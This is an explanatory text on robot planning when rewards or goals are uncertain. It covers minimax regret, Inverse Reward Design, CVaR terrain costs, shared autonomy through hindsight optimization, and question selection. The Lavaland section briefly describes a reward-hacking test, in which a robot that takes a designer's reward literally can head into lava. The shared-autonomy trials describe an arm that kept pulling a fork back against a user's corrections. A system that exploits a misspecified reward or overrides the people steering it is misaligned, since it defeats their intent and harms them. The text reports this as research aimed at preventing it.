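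The adversary always chooses a rival policy that is optimal for some possible reward function, since any other rival would yield a smaller gain. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) calls these policies nondominated and speeds up the calculation by listing them in advance. On the two-route map, both routes are nondominated. The middle route from the previous section, which has cost 8 + g, is dominated because its cost is never the lowest.

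Oh and Kim (2011) explain in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* that a planner that can randomize never needs a dominated policy either. Tossing a coin between the short and long routes costs 7 + g on average, 1 less than the middle route for every g.

A planner that must choose a single route may still want the middle one, even though it is never the best. If g could be anywhere from 0 to 6, the middle route's largest regret is 4, compared with 6 for each of the other two, which makes it the safest single choice.

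To find the nondominated policies, Regan and Boutilier start a list with the best policy for an arbitrary reward function. They change a listed policy's action in one state and check whether any possible reward function would make the changed policy better than every policy on the list. If so, they compute the best policy for that reward function and add it. The search ends when no single change to any listed policy leads to a new policy.

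The length of the list depends much more on the number of unknowns in the reward function than on the size of the map. With two unknowns, going from 4 states to 64 raised the average number of nondominated policies only from about 3 to 11. With 64 states and more unknowns, it rose steeply:

| Unknowns in the reward function | Average number of nondominated policies | Average time to list them |
|---|---|---|
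| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

A partial list of policies is often good enough. Regan and Boutilier prove that if the best policy on the list is within ε of the best policy overall, whatever the true reward function is, then a planner using the list has a maximum regret at most 2ε above the lowest achievable. On maps with 256 states and six unknowns, about 500 policies were enough to bring the relative error in minimax regret below 2%. Generating these policies took under two hours, but computing a plan from them took less than half a second.

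Oh and Kim build the list faster by dividing the possible reward functions into regions, with one nondominated policy best in each. The borders between regions can be calculated directly. For example, a search that starts at g = 2 finds the short route, calculates that it stays best up to g = 3, then crosses that border and finds the long route. The running time grows in proportion to the number of policies, and in Oh and Kim's tests the search was orders of magnitude faster than the earlier one. It cannot shorten the list, however. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, describe the list as usually too long to be of much help, so they add and remove policies while the user answers questions about the reward.

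### Inverse Reward Design

All these rules need a set of possible reward functions, and the expected-cost rule also needs their probabilities. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed getting both from the reward function that the robot's designer wrote. The robot treats this function as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as the definition of it, and infers what the designer could have wanted, given that the function seemed good enough on the test maps.

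Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote and w the true weights. The designer is more likely to write w̃ if a robot that follows w̃ on the training map does well by w. The probability has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann model of a driver, with β now measuring how good the designer is at writing reward functions. Turning this round with Bayes' rule gives the probability of each candidate w:

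P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

φ̃ lists the average feature totals the robot collects when it follows w̃ on the training map, and P(w) is the probability of w before the robot sees w̃. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward function the designer might have written. Dividing by Z(w) prevents a candidate w from seeming likely just because it gives every possible trip a high score.

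Suppose the training map is the two-route map and the designer writes g = 5, so the robot takes the long route. Let β be 1, and suppose that half the penalties the designer could have written lead to the short route and half to the long one. If the true g were 1, the short route's cost would be 4 lower, and the designer would have only a 2% chance of writing a penalty that leads to the long route. That chance would be 98% if the true g were 5 and almost 100% if it were 50. The robot can therefore nearly rule out 1, but it has hardly any evidence to separate 5 from 50, even though the designer wrote 5.

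The same reasoning applies to terrain that the designer forgot. If the training map has no lava, every trip on it crosses zero lava cells, so the weight on lava has no effect on φ̃ or Z(w). If the robot's initial beliefs treat each terrain separately, seeing the designer's reward doesn't change its belief about lava, even if the designer gave lava a weight of 0.

Z(w) is hard to compute because the robot must solve the training map again for each reward function in the sum. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One replaces the full sum with a random sample of reward functions. The other treats φ̃ as if it came from β demonstrations by an expert and then runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

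### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot has to reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured failure as the fraction of test runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

In two of the four conditions, the robot could identify the terrain directly. One tested side effects by giving the robot a sensor reading for lava whose weight in the designer's reward had no effect in training. The other tested reward hacking, in which a robot earns a high score in a way the designer did not intend. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test map one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that took the designer's reward literally could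 therefore head for lava.

In the two harder conditions, the robot received 50 numbers for each cell instead of a terrain label, and lava produced a pattern of numbers that never appeared in training. The designer wanted to assign rewards of 1 to the target, 0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass. In the raw-observation condition, the designer fitted a linear formula to 1,000 examples to predict these rewards from the 50 numbers. In the classifier condition, the designer built a program that labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target and then scored the label.

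In both of the simpler conditions, planners that used Inverse Reward Design entered lava less often than the baseline planner, which took the designer's reward literally. They also avoided lava with raw observations, even though the robot had no lava sensor and the designer had never thought of lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the rates only as a bar chart, marked up to 0.4 for the simpler conditions and 0.8 for the harder ones, so exact figures are not available.

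All the planners did worse with classifier features. The classifier had no label for lava, so it labelled each lava cell as dirt, grass or target. If it had a 10% chance of labelling a lava cell as a target, a map with ten lava cells would have a 65% chance of containing at least one false target, and a literal planner could head for it. The inference was also harder, because the robot looked for rewards that were linear in the raw numbers, but the designer's reward depended on those numbers through a classifier. The robot therefore had to find a linear reward that imitated the behaviour and then work out how uncertain it was about that reward.

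The evidence has some limits even as a simulation. The designers were simulated, and in the simpler conditions their reward functions were random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also chose their planning method by comparing several in those same conditions, which probably inflated the results there. The robot can also consider only reward functions it can represent. If it described terrain only by its red, green and blue values, a weighted sum of them might not match the true reward at all.

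The robots in these tests used worst-case planning, which meant sampling likely sets of weights and looking for a path that did well under the least favourable set. The robot could apply this rule to the whole path or to each cell separately. Suppose a path crosses one cell of mud and one of sand. In one set of weights mud is worth −10 and sand 10, and in another the values are reversed. The path as a whole scores 0 under both sets, but it scores −20 if the robot takes the worst value for each cell.

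Taking the worst case separately for each cell is more cautious than the evidence warrants, but it worked better in Lavaland than taking the worst case for the whole path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think the reason was the limited sample of weights. The worst case for a whole path must come from a single set of weights, and the sample may not contain a set that is pessimistic about every kind of terrain at once. When each cell is judged separately, the worst value for each terrain can come from a different set.

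### Unknown gold and an arbitrary zero

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids unfamiliar things that would be good for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which a worst-case planner treats the same way as lava. If an unknown cell could be worth anything from −100 to 100, the planner values it at −100.

Minimax regret counts a missed opportunity as a loss, but whether it gives a sensible answer depends heavily on the limits someone sets for the value of unknown terrain. If the range is −100 to 100, entering the cell could lose 100 and so could staying out, so a robot that can randomize would drive into possible lava with probability one half. If unknown terrain is rarely worth more than 5 but can destroy the robot, the range should be −100 to 5, and a robot that applies the rule without randomizing would stay out.

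A subtler problem with worst-case planning is that its choice depends on which route the others are scored against. On the two-route map with g between 0 and 4, suppose the robot scores each route by how far its cost falls below the long route's. The long route always scores 0 and the short route scores 6 − 2g, which is −2 at worst, so the robot takes the long route. If it instead scores each route by how far its cost falls below the short route's, the short route always scores 0 and the long route scores 2g − 6, which is −6 at worst, so the robot takes the short route.

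| Route that scores zero | Worst score of the short route | Worst score of the long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | −2 | 0 | Long |
| Short | 0 | −6 | Short |

The better route at each value of g is the same on both scales, so the robot's task has not changed. The comparison of expected costs is also unchanged, because changing the zero adds the same average amount to both routes. The worst-case rule is affected because it compares the two routes' scores at different values of g, where the zero shifts by different amounts.

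Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested several reference points for zero reward. If the starting state always scores zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If the average features from the training map score zero, the robot tries to make trips like those it made in training. This second choice worked best in Lavaland, perhaps because the test maps were so similar to the training maps that the robot could usually find a familiar kind of path. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, a 2023 follow-up, still lists comparison with baseline features as an option for a cautious planner, along with using the worst case for each state or for the whole path.

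Another reference point they tested is log Z, the logarithm of the sum of exp(reward) over all possible paths. The best path dominates this sum, so log Z is usually close to the best available reward. If the sum includes only the two routes, the worst score is about −2.1 for the short route and −6.0 for the long one, almost exactly the negatives of their largest regrets.

Regret does not depend on the arbitrary choice of zero. For each value of g, a route's regret is its cost minus the cost of the best route for that value. Adding the same amount to every route's cost, even an amount that depends on g, leaves this difference unchanged, so the robot takes the short route whichever zero is used.

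However, regret depends on which routes are available, including ones the robot will not take. Suppose a third route has three dirt cells and one cell of an unknown surface that costs between 0 and 20. If that surface is free, the third route costs only 3, so the largest regret rises to 9 for the short route and 7 for the long one. The third route's largest regret is 19. Adding this route therefore makes a robot that minimizes its largest regret without randomizing switch from the short route to the long one. A worst-case planner would take the long route with or without the third.

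### Planning over rewards inferred from demonstrations

Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply minimax regret to reward functions inferred from an expert's behaviour. Standard inverse reinforcement learning picks the single reward function that best fits the demonstrations. Their method, PAGAR, keeps every reward function under which the expert comes within a chosen margin of the best possible result. It then trains a policy to minimise its largest regret over that set. A second policy learns to do as well as it can under whichever reward function currently gives the first policy the most regret.

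Suppose an expert takes the short route and the margin is 1. The short route can then cost at most 11, so g can be anything from 0 to 3.5. If the new gate from the previous section then shortens the long route to 6 dirt cells, the short route's largest regret is 5 (at g = 3.5) and the long route's is 2 (at g = 0). A robot that minimizes its largest regret without randomizing therefore takes the long route through the gate, even though the expert took the short route.

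If the margin is too small, the set may leave out every reward function that captures the task, but if it is too large, the set includes so many conflicting reward functions that no policy can do well under all of them. Zhou and Li suggest starting with a small set and adjusting it based on how well the policy performs. In their experiments, PAGAR did better than standard imitation methods on complex tasks with few demonstrations and when the environment changed after training.

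### Terrain costs learned from driving

Off-road vehicles face a version of the Lavaland problem because they have to judge the cost of ground they have never driven on, often without seeing it clearly. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that learns these costs from about four hours of expert driving in a full-size all-terrain vehicle, at two sites and in all four seasons.

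The vehicle builds a map of the surrounding 100 by 100 metres, and a neural network predicts a cost for each cell. During training, a planner finds the best path under the current costs and compares it with the expert's path. The network then raises the cost of cells only on the planner's path and lowers the cost of cells only on the expert's. It also learns to predict parts of the map that the vehicle can't yet see, which the researchers call inpainting.

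For each cell, the network gives probabilities for a range of possible costs. The planner turns these into one number using conditional value at risk (CVaR). At level 0, CVaR is the mean. At level 0.8, it is the average of the worst 20% of the distribution, and as the level approaches 1, it approaches the worst case. If g is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, then at level 0 the robot plans with g = 2 and takes the short route. At level 0.4, it averages 2, 3 and 4 to get g = 3, and the routes tie. At level 0.8, it plans with g = 4 and takes the long route.

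The system adjusts the level as it drives, becoming more cautious at high speed and less cautious at low speed, which helps it avoid getting stuck in front of terrain that only might be bad. Like the cell-by-cell planner in Lavaland, it applies the measure to each cell separately, so it can be too cautious about a path whose cells are unlikely to all be bad at once.

Triest and colleagues tested four versions on a course of about 1.4 km, partly off the trail, in snow. A safety operator took over if a collision seemed imminent or the vehicle stopped making progress.

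| Version | Interventions | Of which collisions | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned costs, planning with the mean | 2 | 2 | 4.79 |
| Learned costs, planning with CVaR | 1 | 0 | 4.49 |
| Hand-designed cost formula, tuned on demonstrations | 1 | 1 | 5.23 |
| Smaller network without inpainting | 4 | 1 | 4.33 |

The most informative test used traffic cones on the trail, since the training data contained none. The version that planned with the mean gave the cones too low a cost and drove at them. The predicted costs for those cells were widely spread, so the version with CVaR gave the cones a high cost and went round them through the grass. Inverse Reward Design was meant to produce the same behaviour around lava, though some of the uncertainty here was about what the cameras and laser scanner were detecting rather than how bad it would be to hit it.

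The extra caution made the vehicle about 6% slower than the same network planning with the mean. With so few interventions, one more or less would change the ranking, and the hand-designed formula needed only one at the highest speed. The abstract's 80% reduction in navigation errors seems to be relative to the network without inpainting, and to count collisions twice, since interventions already include them. Counting only interventions, the reduction is from four to one, or 75%.

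Much of the improvement came from better maps. On recorded drives at the main site, training the network to predict unseen terrain reduced the average gap between its paths and the expert's from 1.77 to 1.39 on the researchers' distance measure. At the second site, the hand-designed formula and the learned costs both had a gap of 1.40. Triest and colleagues call their handling of uncertainty rudimentary and expect a more principled method to work better around objects the vehicle has never seen.

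## Setting off before the destination is known

A robot can often set off before it knows its destination, because the best routes to different places may begin with the same steps.

Suppose a robot at (0,0) on an open grid can move up, down, left or right. Its goal is either (4,6) or (−4,6), but it does not know which. Each is 10 steps away, and a shortest route to either can start with six steps straight up, so the robot can cover 60% of the trip without knowing which is its goal.

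If the robot goes k steps the wrong way from there before someone tells it the destination, it has to retrace them, which adds 2k steps to the trip. If it finds out only when it reaches the wrong place, the trip takes 18 steps instead of 10.

A planner that treats (4,6) as the certain destination has no basis for choosing among the 210 shortest routes from (0,0), only one of which starts with six steps up. If the planner commits to (4,6) too early, it may start with steps to the right, and each of those adds two steps to the route if the true destination is (−4,6).

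The shared steps add no distance only because the robot can't move diagonally. A robot that can drive in any direction is 7.2 units from each place. If it drives straight up for 3 units and then learns the destination, it travels 8 units in total. If it spends those 3 units heading for one of the two places, it travels 7.2 units if it guessed right and about 9.7 if it guessed wrong. Driving straight up gives the shorter expected trip unless one destination is more than about 68% likely.

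### Helping with every possible goal at once

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, apply this idea to shared autonomy, where a person steers a robot with a joystick and the robot adds movements of its own. Only the person knows the goal. The robot helps with all the possible goals, weighting each by its probability, whereas many earlier systems predicted a single goal and then helped the person reach it.

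The method treats the person's goal as a hidden part of the state. The full state is a pair (x, g), where x is the robot's position and g is the person's goal. The robot can observe x but not g, and g stays fixed. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The robot starts with a list of possible goals and a probability for each.

Every joystick input u changes these probabilities. The model assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about the goal:

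b(g) ∝ p(g) × p(u₁ | x₁, g) × p(u₂ | x₂, g) × …

On the grid, a push upwards from (0,0) is equally good for both goals, so it leaves their probabilities at 50%. At (0,6), a push to the right starts a four-step route to (4,6) or a six-step route to (−4,6). If β is 1 and the person can push only left or right, someone who wants (4,6) pushes right 88% of the time, and someone who wants (−4,6) does so 12% of the time. One push to the right therefore raises the probability of (4,6) to 88%, and a second raises it to 98%.

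Only the person's inputs count as evidence about the goal. If the robot also counted its own movements, it would move towards the goal it already considered most likely, treat that movement as evidence, and become more confident without any new information from the person.

The robot then picks the action a with the lowest expected cost-to-go, which is the cost of the action plus everything still to come:

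Q(b, a, u) = Σ b(g) × Q_g(x, a, u).

Q_g is the cost of taking action a now and then acting as well as possible for goal g. At (0,0), a step up gives a total cost of 10 for either goal, while a step to the right gives 10 for one and 12 for the other. The robot therefore goes up unless it is certain of the goal, in which case the two steps may tie. At (0,6), if the goal is (4,6) with probability p, a step to the right shortens the expected remaining distance by 2p − 1, which is zero when p is 50% and 0.76 when p is 88%.

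Javdani and colleagues show the same pattern for a robot hand. When the hand is directly between two objects, the robot's help grows in proportion to the difference between their probabilities of being the goal. The robot helps even if both objects are equally likely to be the goal when moving forward brings the hand closer to both.

Adding up the goals' costs in this way is called hindsight optimization, or QMDP. An exact solution would have to consider every belief the robot might hold later, which takes too much computation for a robot arm. Hindsight optimization instead assumes that the robot will learn the goal right after its next action, and so calculates each Q_g as if that goal were known. Its estimate is never higher than the true expected cost. At (0,0) the estimate is 10 steps, but a robot that gets no information until it reaches one of the goals needs 10 steps half the time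 and 18 the other half, or 14 on average.

A predict-then-act system waits to help until one goal is probable enough. After six upward pushes, both goals on the grid still have a probability of 50%, so such a system would not help on that part of the trip, even though both goals require the same movements.

### Trials with robot arms

The user studies tested robot arms and a task at a shared table. None of them involved a robot driving to a destination.

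In the 2015 study, ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to make a robot arm grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. Each person grasped each object once with hindsight optimization and once with a predict-then-act method. With hindsight optimization, they were faster and moved the joysticks less, and both differences were statistically significant.

Participants, however, leaned towards predict-then-act. When asked whether they would like to use each method, they gave it an average of 4.9 on a seven-point scale and hindsight optimization 4.1. They also leaned towards predict-then-act when they compared the two directly, although neither difference was significant. They did feel significantly more in control with predict-then-act. One person who had become faster with hindsight optimization still disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own". Some participants let the robot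 do most of the work and corrected it now and then, while those who preferred predict-then-act often pushed against it.

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) added a harder task. Participants used a joystick to position a fork above one of three bites of food so that the arm could spear it. The joystick controlled only two directions of movement at a time, and participants pressed a button to switch between three modes. The analysis covered 22 able-bodied people, who tried each of four methods five times: no assistance, predict-then-act, hindsight optimization, and full autonomy.

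Hindsight optimization took 18.5 seconds on average. The predict-then-act method took 29.4 seconds just to become confident enough to start helping, and it gave no help 69% of the time. Participants succeeded more often with hindsight optimization than with predict-then-act or no assistance. They also moved the joystick less and switched modes less, and eight never switched modes.

The hardest part was turning the fork to point downwards. Every bite required this turn first, so it played the same role as the six steps up on the grid. The grasping task needed little rotation, and a predict-then-act system could do it near the object, when the goal was already clear. This may be why opinions differed between the tasks. With the fork, participants liked hindsight optimization more than predict-then-act and ranked it higher, even though they again felt less in control. They did not rank it significantly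 higher than unassisted control.

Full autonomy was faster still, but it chose the bite itself, and one participant complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". When the camera misjudged a bite's position under hindsight optimization, the arm kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while the person tried to correct it, because the right spot was not on its list of possible goals.

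In the third task, a person wrapped gifts by tying ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped them, and the robot had to avoid the box the person was working on. Hindsight optimization let the robot start towards a box the person was unlikely to choose next, and change course if the person chose it. Javdani and colleagues compared this with a fixed random order and with a robot that committed to a box once it was 50% confident of the person's choice. They counted a collision whenever the robot's hand came within 8 cm of the person's.

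| How the robot chose boxes | Robot's average time | Average time for the whole task | Trials with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random order | 46.4 s | 58.6 s | 12 of 26 |
| Predict, then commit | 56.7 s | 60.6 s | 8 of 26 |
| Hindsight optimization | 64.6 s | 65.9 s | 0 of 26 |

Hindsight optimization was the safest method but the slowest, partly because the robot kept replanning. People spent less time waiting for this robot than for the fixed-order one (0.46 seconds versus 1.62). They gave lower ratings after a collision, but beyond that the method had no significant effect on ratings.

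### When nobody reveals the goal

Hindsight optimization assumes that the robot will soon know the goal, so it assigns no value to finding out. Suppose a screen at (0,−1), one step behind the robot, displays the destination, and the robot has no other way to learn it before arriving. Going to the screen first makes the trip 12 steps long, while setting off without looking takes 14 on average. But the planner calculates a trip of 10 steps if the robot first moves up and 12 if it first moves down, so the robot never goes to the screen.

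The robot can also get stuck. If waiting costs as much as moving, then at (0,6) a step left, a step right and a pause all have an expected cost of 5. The robot might pause repeatedly, each time expecting to learn the destination a moment later.

Javdani and colleagues accept this weakness because people in shared autonomy keep moving the joystick, which gives the robot information anyway. They also expect people to get frustrated with a robot that treats them as a source of answers. A robot designed to find out the goal would go where people with different goals would push the joystick in the most different directions. On the grid, (0,6) is such a place and the shared steps lead there without a detour, but elsewhere the robot might have to make one. *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (2020) presents an algorithm for making the person's goal easier to infer. Some robots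 can also ask the person what the goal is.

The method makes other strong assumptions. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that the robot must know in advance which goals are possible, how a person would act to reach each one, and what its own actions will do.

The person can be uncertain too. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot that is confident its user wants a packet of tissues, but the user can't see this and doesn't know whether to keep steering or let go of the joystick. The paper proposes a robot that chooses movements that advance towards the inferred goal and show the user which goal it is. This can conflict with taking shared steps first, since six steps up would not show the user which place the robot is heading for.

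### An unknown goal and a preferred way round

A person who steers a robot to the right may want it to reach a goal on the right or pass an obstacle on that side. Peltzer, Asmar and colleagues (2023) address both goal ambiguity and reward ambiguity in *Incorporating Human Path Preferences in Robot Navigation with Minimal Interventions* by inferring the goal and the preferred path together. Their robot has a map and a list of possible goals, and a person occasionally indicates a direction.

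Suppose a small table at (0,1) blocks the way up on the grid, so the robot has to step left or right first. The person pushes right. If the robot considers only the goal, it raises the probability of (4,6) from 50% to 88%, as before. If it also thinks there is a 50% chance that the person cares which side of the table it passes, with either side equally likely, the push raises the probability only to 69%. If it is certain that the person has a preferred side but has no idea which, the probability stays at 50%.

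A path preference could involve every obstacle on the map, so the number of combinations of goals and preferences grows quickly. Peltzer and colleagues divide the free space into regions by extending the edges of the obstacles, and define a preference as the neighbouring region the person wants the robot to enter next. They assume that each input depends only on the goal and the preference for the robot's current region. With eight regions, three neighbours each and ten goals, the robot has to update 30 combinations instead of 65,610.

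They tested the method in simulation on a 10-by-10 grid. A run succeeded if the robot reached the goal within 30 steps and always moved between regions as the simulated person preferred. The "compliant" robot in the table followed the last direction it received for five steps and then stopped. The "blended" robot inferred both the goal and the path, but followed the person's input directly when it was too uncertain.

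| Steps between inputs | Compliant | Goal only | Goal and path | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 28% | 55% | 55% |
| 5 | 33% | 18% | 42% | 39% |
| 10 | 33% | 17% | 41% | 44% |
| 20 | 17% | 17% | 34% | 44% |
| 30 | 17% | 16% | 30% | 34% |

Obeying the person's directions worked best when they came at every step, but inferring the goal and path worked better when they were rarer. The comparison with the robot that inferred only the goal is somewhat unfair, because that robot ignored path preferences and the test counted any violation of them as a failure. Better evidence comes from a case where the goal was in the upper left but the person wanted the robot to pass an obstacle on the right. The goal-only robot became overconfident that the goal was elsewhere. When the directions finally pointed to the actual goal, it corrected its estimate too slowly to search there in time.

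Even the better methods failed in more than half the runs when inputs came every five steps or less often. The people were simulated, with path preferences that the researchers had written into the maps. When the regions are small, the method can also wrongly treat a push meant to correct the next step as a preference about the route.

The planner in these tests assumed that it would receive no further input, which is the opposite of what hindsight optimization assumes. Neither assumption gives the robot a reason to seek information from the person.

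Recent work on wheelchairs suggests that users have preferences that neither a list of goals nor a choice of side can express. *Feasibility of Embodied Dynamics Based Bayesian Learning for Continuous Pursuit Motion Control* (2025) describes a wheelchair user at an airport who would rather wait for a crowd to clear than drive round it. In the arm studies by Javdani and colleagues, staying close to a possible goal raised the probability the system assigned to it. A wheelchair that used the same rule might start steering someone into a shop because they had paused outside it. *CoNav Chair* (2025) presents an indoor wheelchair that shares control with its user.

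### What it means to give each place 50%

As with the order to go to "the door", a probability of 50% on each of two places can mean that the robot doesn't know which one the user wants or that the user would accept either. Javdani and colleagues use different formulas for the two cases. A robot hand can grasp a ball in many ways, 16 in their example, and any of them will do, so the cost-to-go for the ball is the lowest cost among its grasps. But the robot doesn't know which object the person wants, so it averages the costs over the objects.

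The same difference applies on the grid. At (4,6), the remaining distance is 0 if the user accepts either place, but the expected remaining distance is 4 if only one is right and both are equally likely.

Conkey and Hermans argue for describing goals as probability distributions. Their planner predicts a distribution of where the robot might end up and compares it with the goal distribution. When the goal distribution has two peaks, the plan depends on the comparison used. If the planner penalizes final positions that are unlikely to be goals, the robot goes to one of the peaks. If it penalizes possible goals that the robot is unlikely to end up at, the robot stops between them. On the grid, with a bell-shaped prediction of fixed width, the second comparison amounts to minimizing the average squared distance to the two places, which is 16 at the midpoint (0,6) and 32 at (4,6).

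Whether stopping between the two places makes sense depends on what the probabilities mean.

| What 50% on each place means | Result of stopping at (0,6) | Result of going to (4,6) |
|---|---|---|
| The user accepts either place | Failure | Success |
| One place is right, and nobody will say which | Failure | Success half the time |
| One place is right, and someone will soon say which | Four steps left | Either no steps left or eight |

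Conkey and Hermans expect most tasks to require going to one peak, but suggest that stopping between peaks could suit a surveillance robot that has to stay near several targets.

The width of a single peak can be just as ambiguous. In another of their simulations, the robot rolled a ball towards a bell-shaped goal distribution, and a noisy patch of ground made the ball's path less predictable. One planner avoided the patch and kept the ball close to the centre. Another, trying to match the whole distribution, sent the ball past the patch to spread out its final positions. That makes sense if the user wants the balls scattered, but if the width means that the robot is unsure of a single true target, the added noise only increases the error. For a target with variance σ² along a line, a ball that always lands at the centre has an average squared error of σ². A ball whose landing places have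 the same variance but are independent of the target has an error of 2σ².

When the user doesn't care which goal the robot reaches, planning with a distribution of goals can keep the robot from choosing one too early. Conkey and Hermans gave a simulated arm a distribution of hand positions around a box. About 40% of the positions they sampled were out of reach, so a planner that picked one at random would first have to check that the arm could reach it. Their planner used the whole distribution, and 96% of its plans led to a group of positions, most of which the arm could reach.

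Conkey and Hermans also tested a robot that had to intercept a moving target. It updated its estimate of the target's position as it drove, and its measurements became more accurate as it got closer. At first it planned to pass between two obstacles, but new measurements led it to go round them on the right. Getting closer reduced its uncertainty, although the planner did not choose the route for that purpose. They suggest that a different objective might encourage exploration, but the robot would need to predict what it would observe.

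### Hard and soft goals

A spread-out distribution can also express how strongly an agent prefers a goal it already knows. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) studies this in active inference, where an agent has a distribution over preferred states instead of a reward function. The agent favours plans whose predicted states are close to that distribution, and plans that would help it learn how its environment works.

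Torresan and colleagues tested agents that had to cross a 3 by 3 grid from the top left cell to the bottom right, with no advance information about what their actions would do. A hard goal put nearly all of an agent's preference on the final cell, while a soft goal also gave some preference to other cells, and more to those closer to the final one. Some agents of each type also had an intermediate goal for every step. The researchers trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

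With intermediate goals, all the hard-goal agents succeeded from the eighth episode on, while some soft-goal agents still failed occasionally. Without intermediate goals, the soft-goal agents did slightly better, spending 15% of their time at the final cell compared with 14.2% for the hard-goal agents. An agent could reach that cell only at the last of an episode's five time steps, so the highest possible figure was 20%, and the results correspond to success in about 75% and 71% of episodes. That difference is small for a test with ten agents of each kind on a single tiny map.

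The hard intermediate goals prescribed one of six equally short routes. Agents without these goals made more mistakes but eventually found all six routes, which Torresan and colleagues suggest could help if something blocked one of them.

The agents without intermediate goals also had an incentive to try unfamiliar plans. If an agent places 92% of its preference on the final cell and 1% on each of the other eight, a plan certain to end in one wrong cell has a mismatch of 4.6, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence that active inference uses. A plan the agent knows nothing about, which might end in any of the nine cells, has a mismatch of only 1.9. The agent therefore prefers the unfamiliar plan to the one it knows will fail, and learns where the plan leads by trying it. A soft goal weakens this effect. Unlike a robot that uses hindsight optimization, such an agent acts in ways that reduce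 its uncertainty. That uncertainty is about the effects of its actions, since it knew the goal from the start.

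## Which questions about the cost function are worth asking

A robot that doesn't know a cost can ask someone, but people tire of answering questions, so it should ask the ones that help it choose a route. Suppose g on the two-route map is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, and the owner of the grass will say whether g is above any number the robot names. The best route depends only on whether g is above 3, so the robot can choose after one question if it asks about 3. Asking about 5 reveals the most about g, because either answer halves the range, but if g turns out to be below 5, the robot still doesn't know which route to take. If it keeps halving the range, it needs two questions on average before it can choose.

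Many systems still choose the question that reveals the most about the weights. *CRED* (2026), for example, designs the maps on which people compare routes so that their answers reduce the robot's uncertainty about the weights as much as possible. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that this can waste questions, because many sets of weights lead to the same behaviour. This approach also gives a weight that affects only a few routes the same importance as one that affects most.

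### Decision regions

Javdani, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*, describe the problem in terms of hypotheses, tests and decisions. A hypothesis is one way things might be, such as a particular value of g. A test is a question or measurement that rules out every hypothesis inconsistent with its result. Each decision has a decision region, the set of all hypotheses under which it would succeed. Regions can overlap because several decisions may succeed under the same hypothesis. The robot can stop testing as soon as a single region contains all the remaining hypotheses.

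Suppose g is 1, 3 or 5, with equal probability. The short route is best if g is 1, the long route is best if g is 5, and the two are equally good if g is 3. The questions "Is g exactly 3?" and "Is g above 4?" are equally informative, since each separates one value from the other two. But a no to the first leaves 1 and 5, which have different best routes, while either answer to the second is enough to choose a best route.

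Javdani and colleagues' algorithm, Hyperedge Cutting, finds such questions by listing the combinations of hypotheses that stand in the way of a decision:

1. Group together the hypotheses for which the same decisions succeed.
2. List every combination of k groups, with repeats allowed, that no single decision region contains. Give each combination a weight equal to the product of its groups' probabilities.
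3. Ask the question that is expected to eliminate the most weight. An answer eliminates a combination if it rules out any of its members.
4. Repeat until no combinations are left.

With the three values of g, k is 3 and the list is (1, 1, 5), (1, 3, 5) and (1, 5, 5), each with a weight of 1/27. "Is g above 4?" eliminates all three triples whichever the answer. "Is g exactly 3?" eliminates all three if the answer is yes but only (1, 3, 5) if it is no, so it eliminates 5/9 of the weight on average. Listing pairs instead of triples would not always be enough, because each pair among three hypotheses may share a successful decision even though no decision works for all three.

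Javdani and colleagues prove that the list is empty exactly when one decision succeeds under every remaining hypothesis. They also prove that the average number of questions is at most k ln(1/p) + 1 times the lowest possible average, where p is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. This factor is 4.3 for the three values of g, but about 54 for 2,000 equally likely hypotheses and k = 7. The guarantee is therefore weak for large problems, and the experiments are more informative.

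One experiment used a database of 1,682 films grouped into overlapping categories. A simulated user had a film in mind and said which of two others was closer to it, and the system had to find a category that contained that film.

| Rule for choosing the next question | Questions with 8 categories, each film in 2 | Questions with 12 categories, each film in 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperedge Cutting | 6.7 | 5.3 |
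| Assign each film to one of its categories at random, then separate the categories | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Rule out as much probability as possible | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| Maximize the chance of success if the next question were the last | 10.3 | 8.8 |

In another experiment, a robot hand had to find a button by touch and push it. Hyperedge Cutting again needed fewer tests than the methods that reduced uncertainty indiscriminately. But the rule that looks only one question ahead did just as well, probably because two or three touches were usually enough. Hyperedge Cutting also assumes that every answer is correct, and its computing time can grow exponentially with k.

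### Asking about the rewards that drive regret

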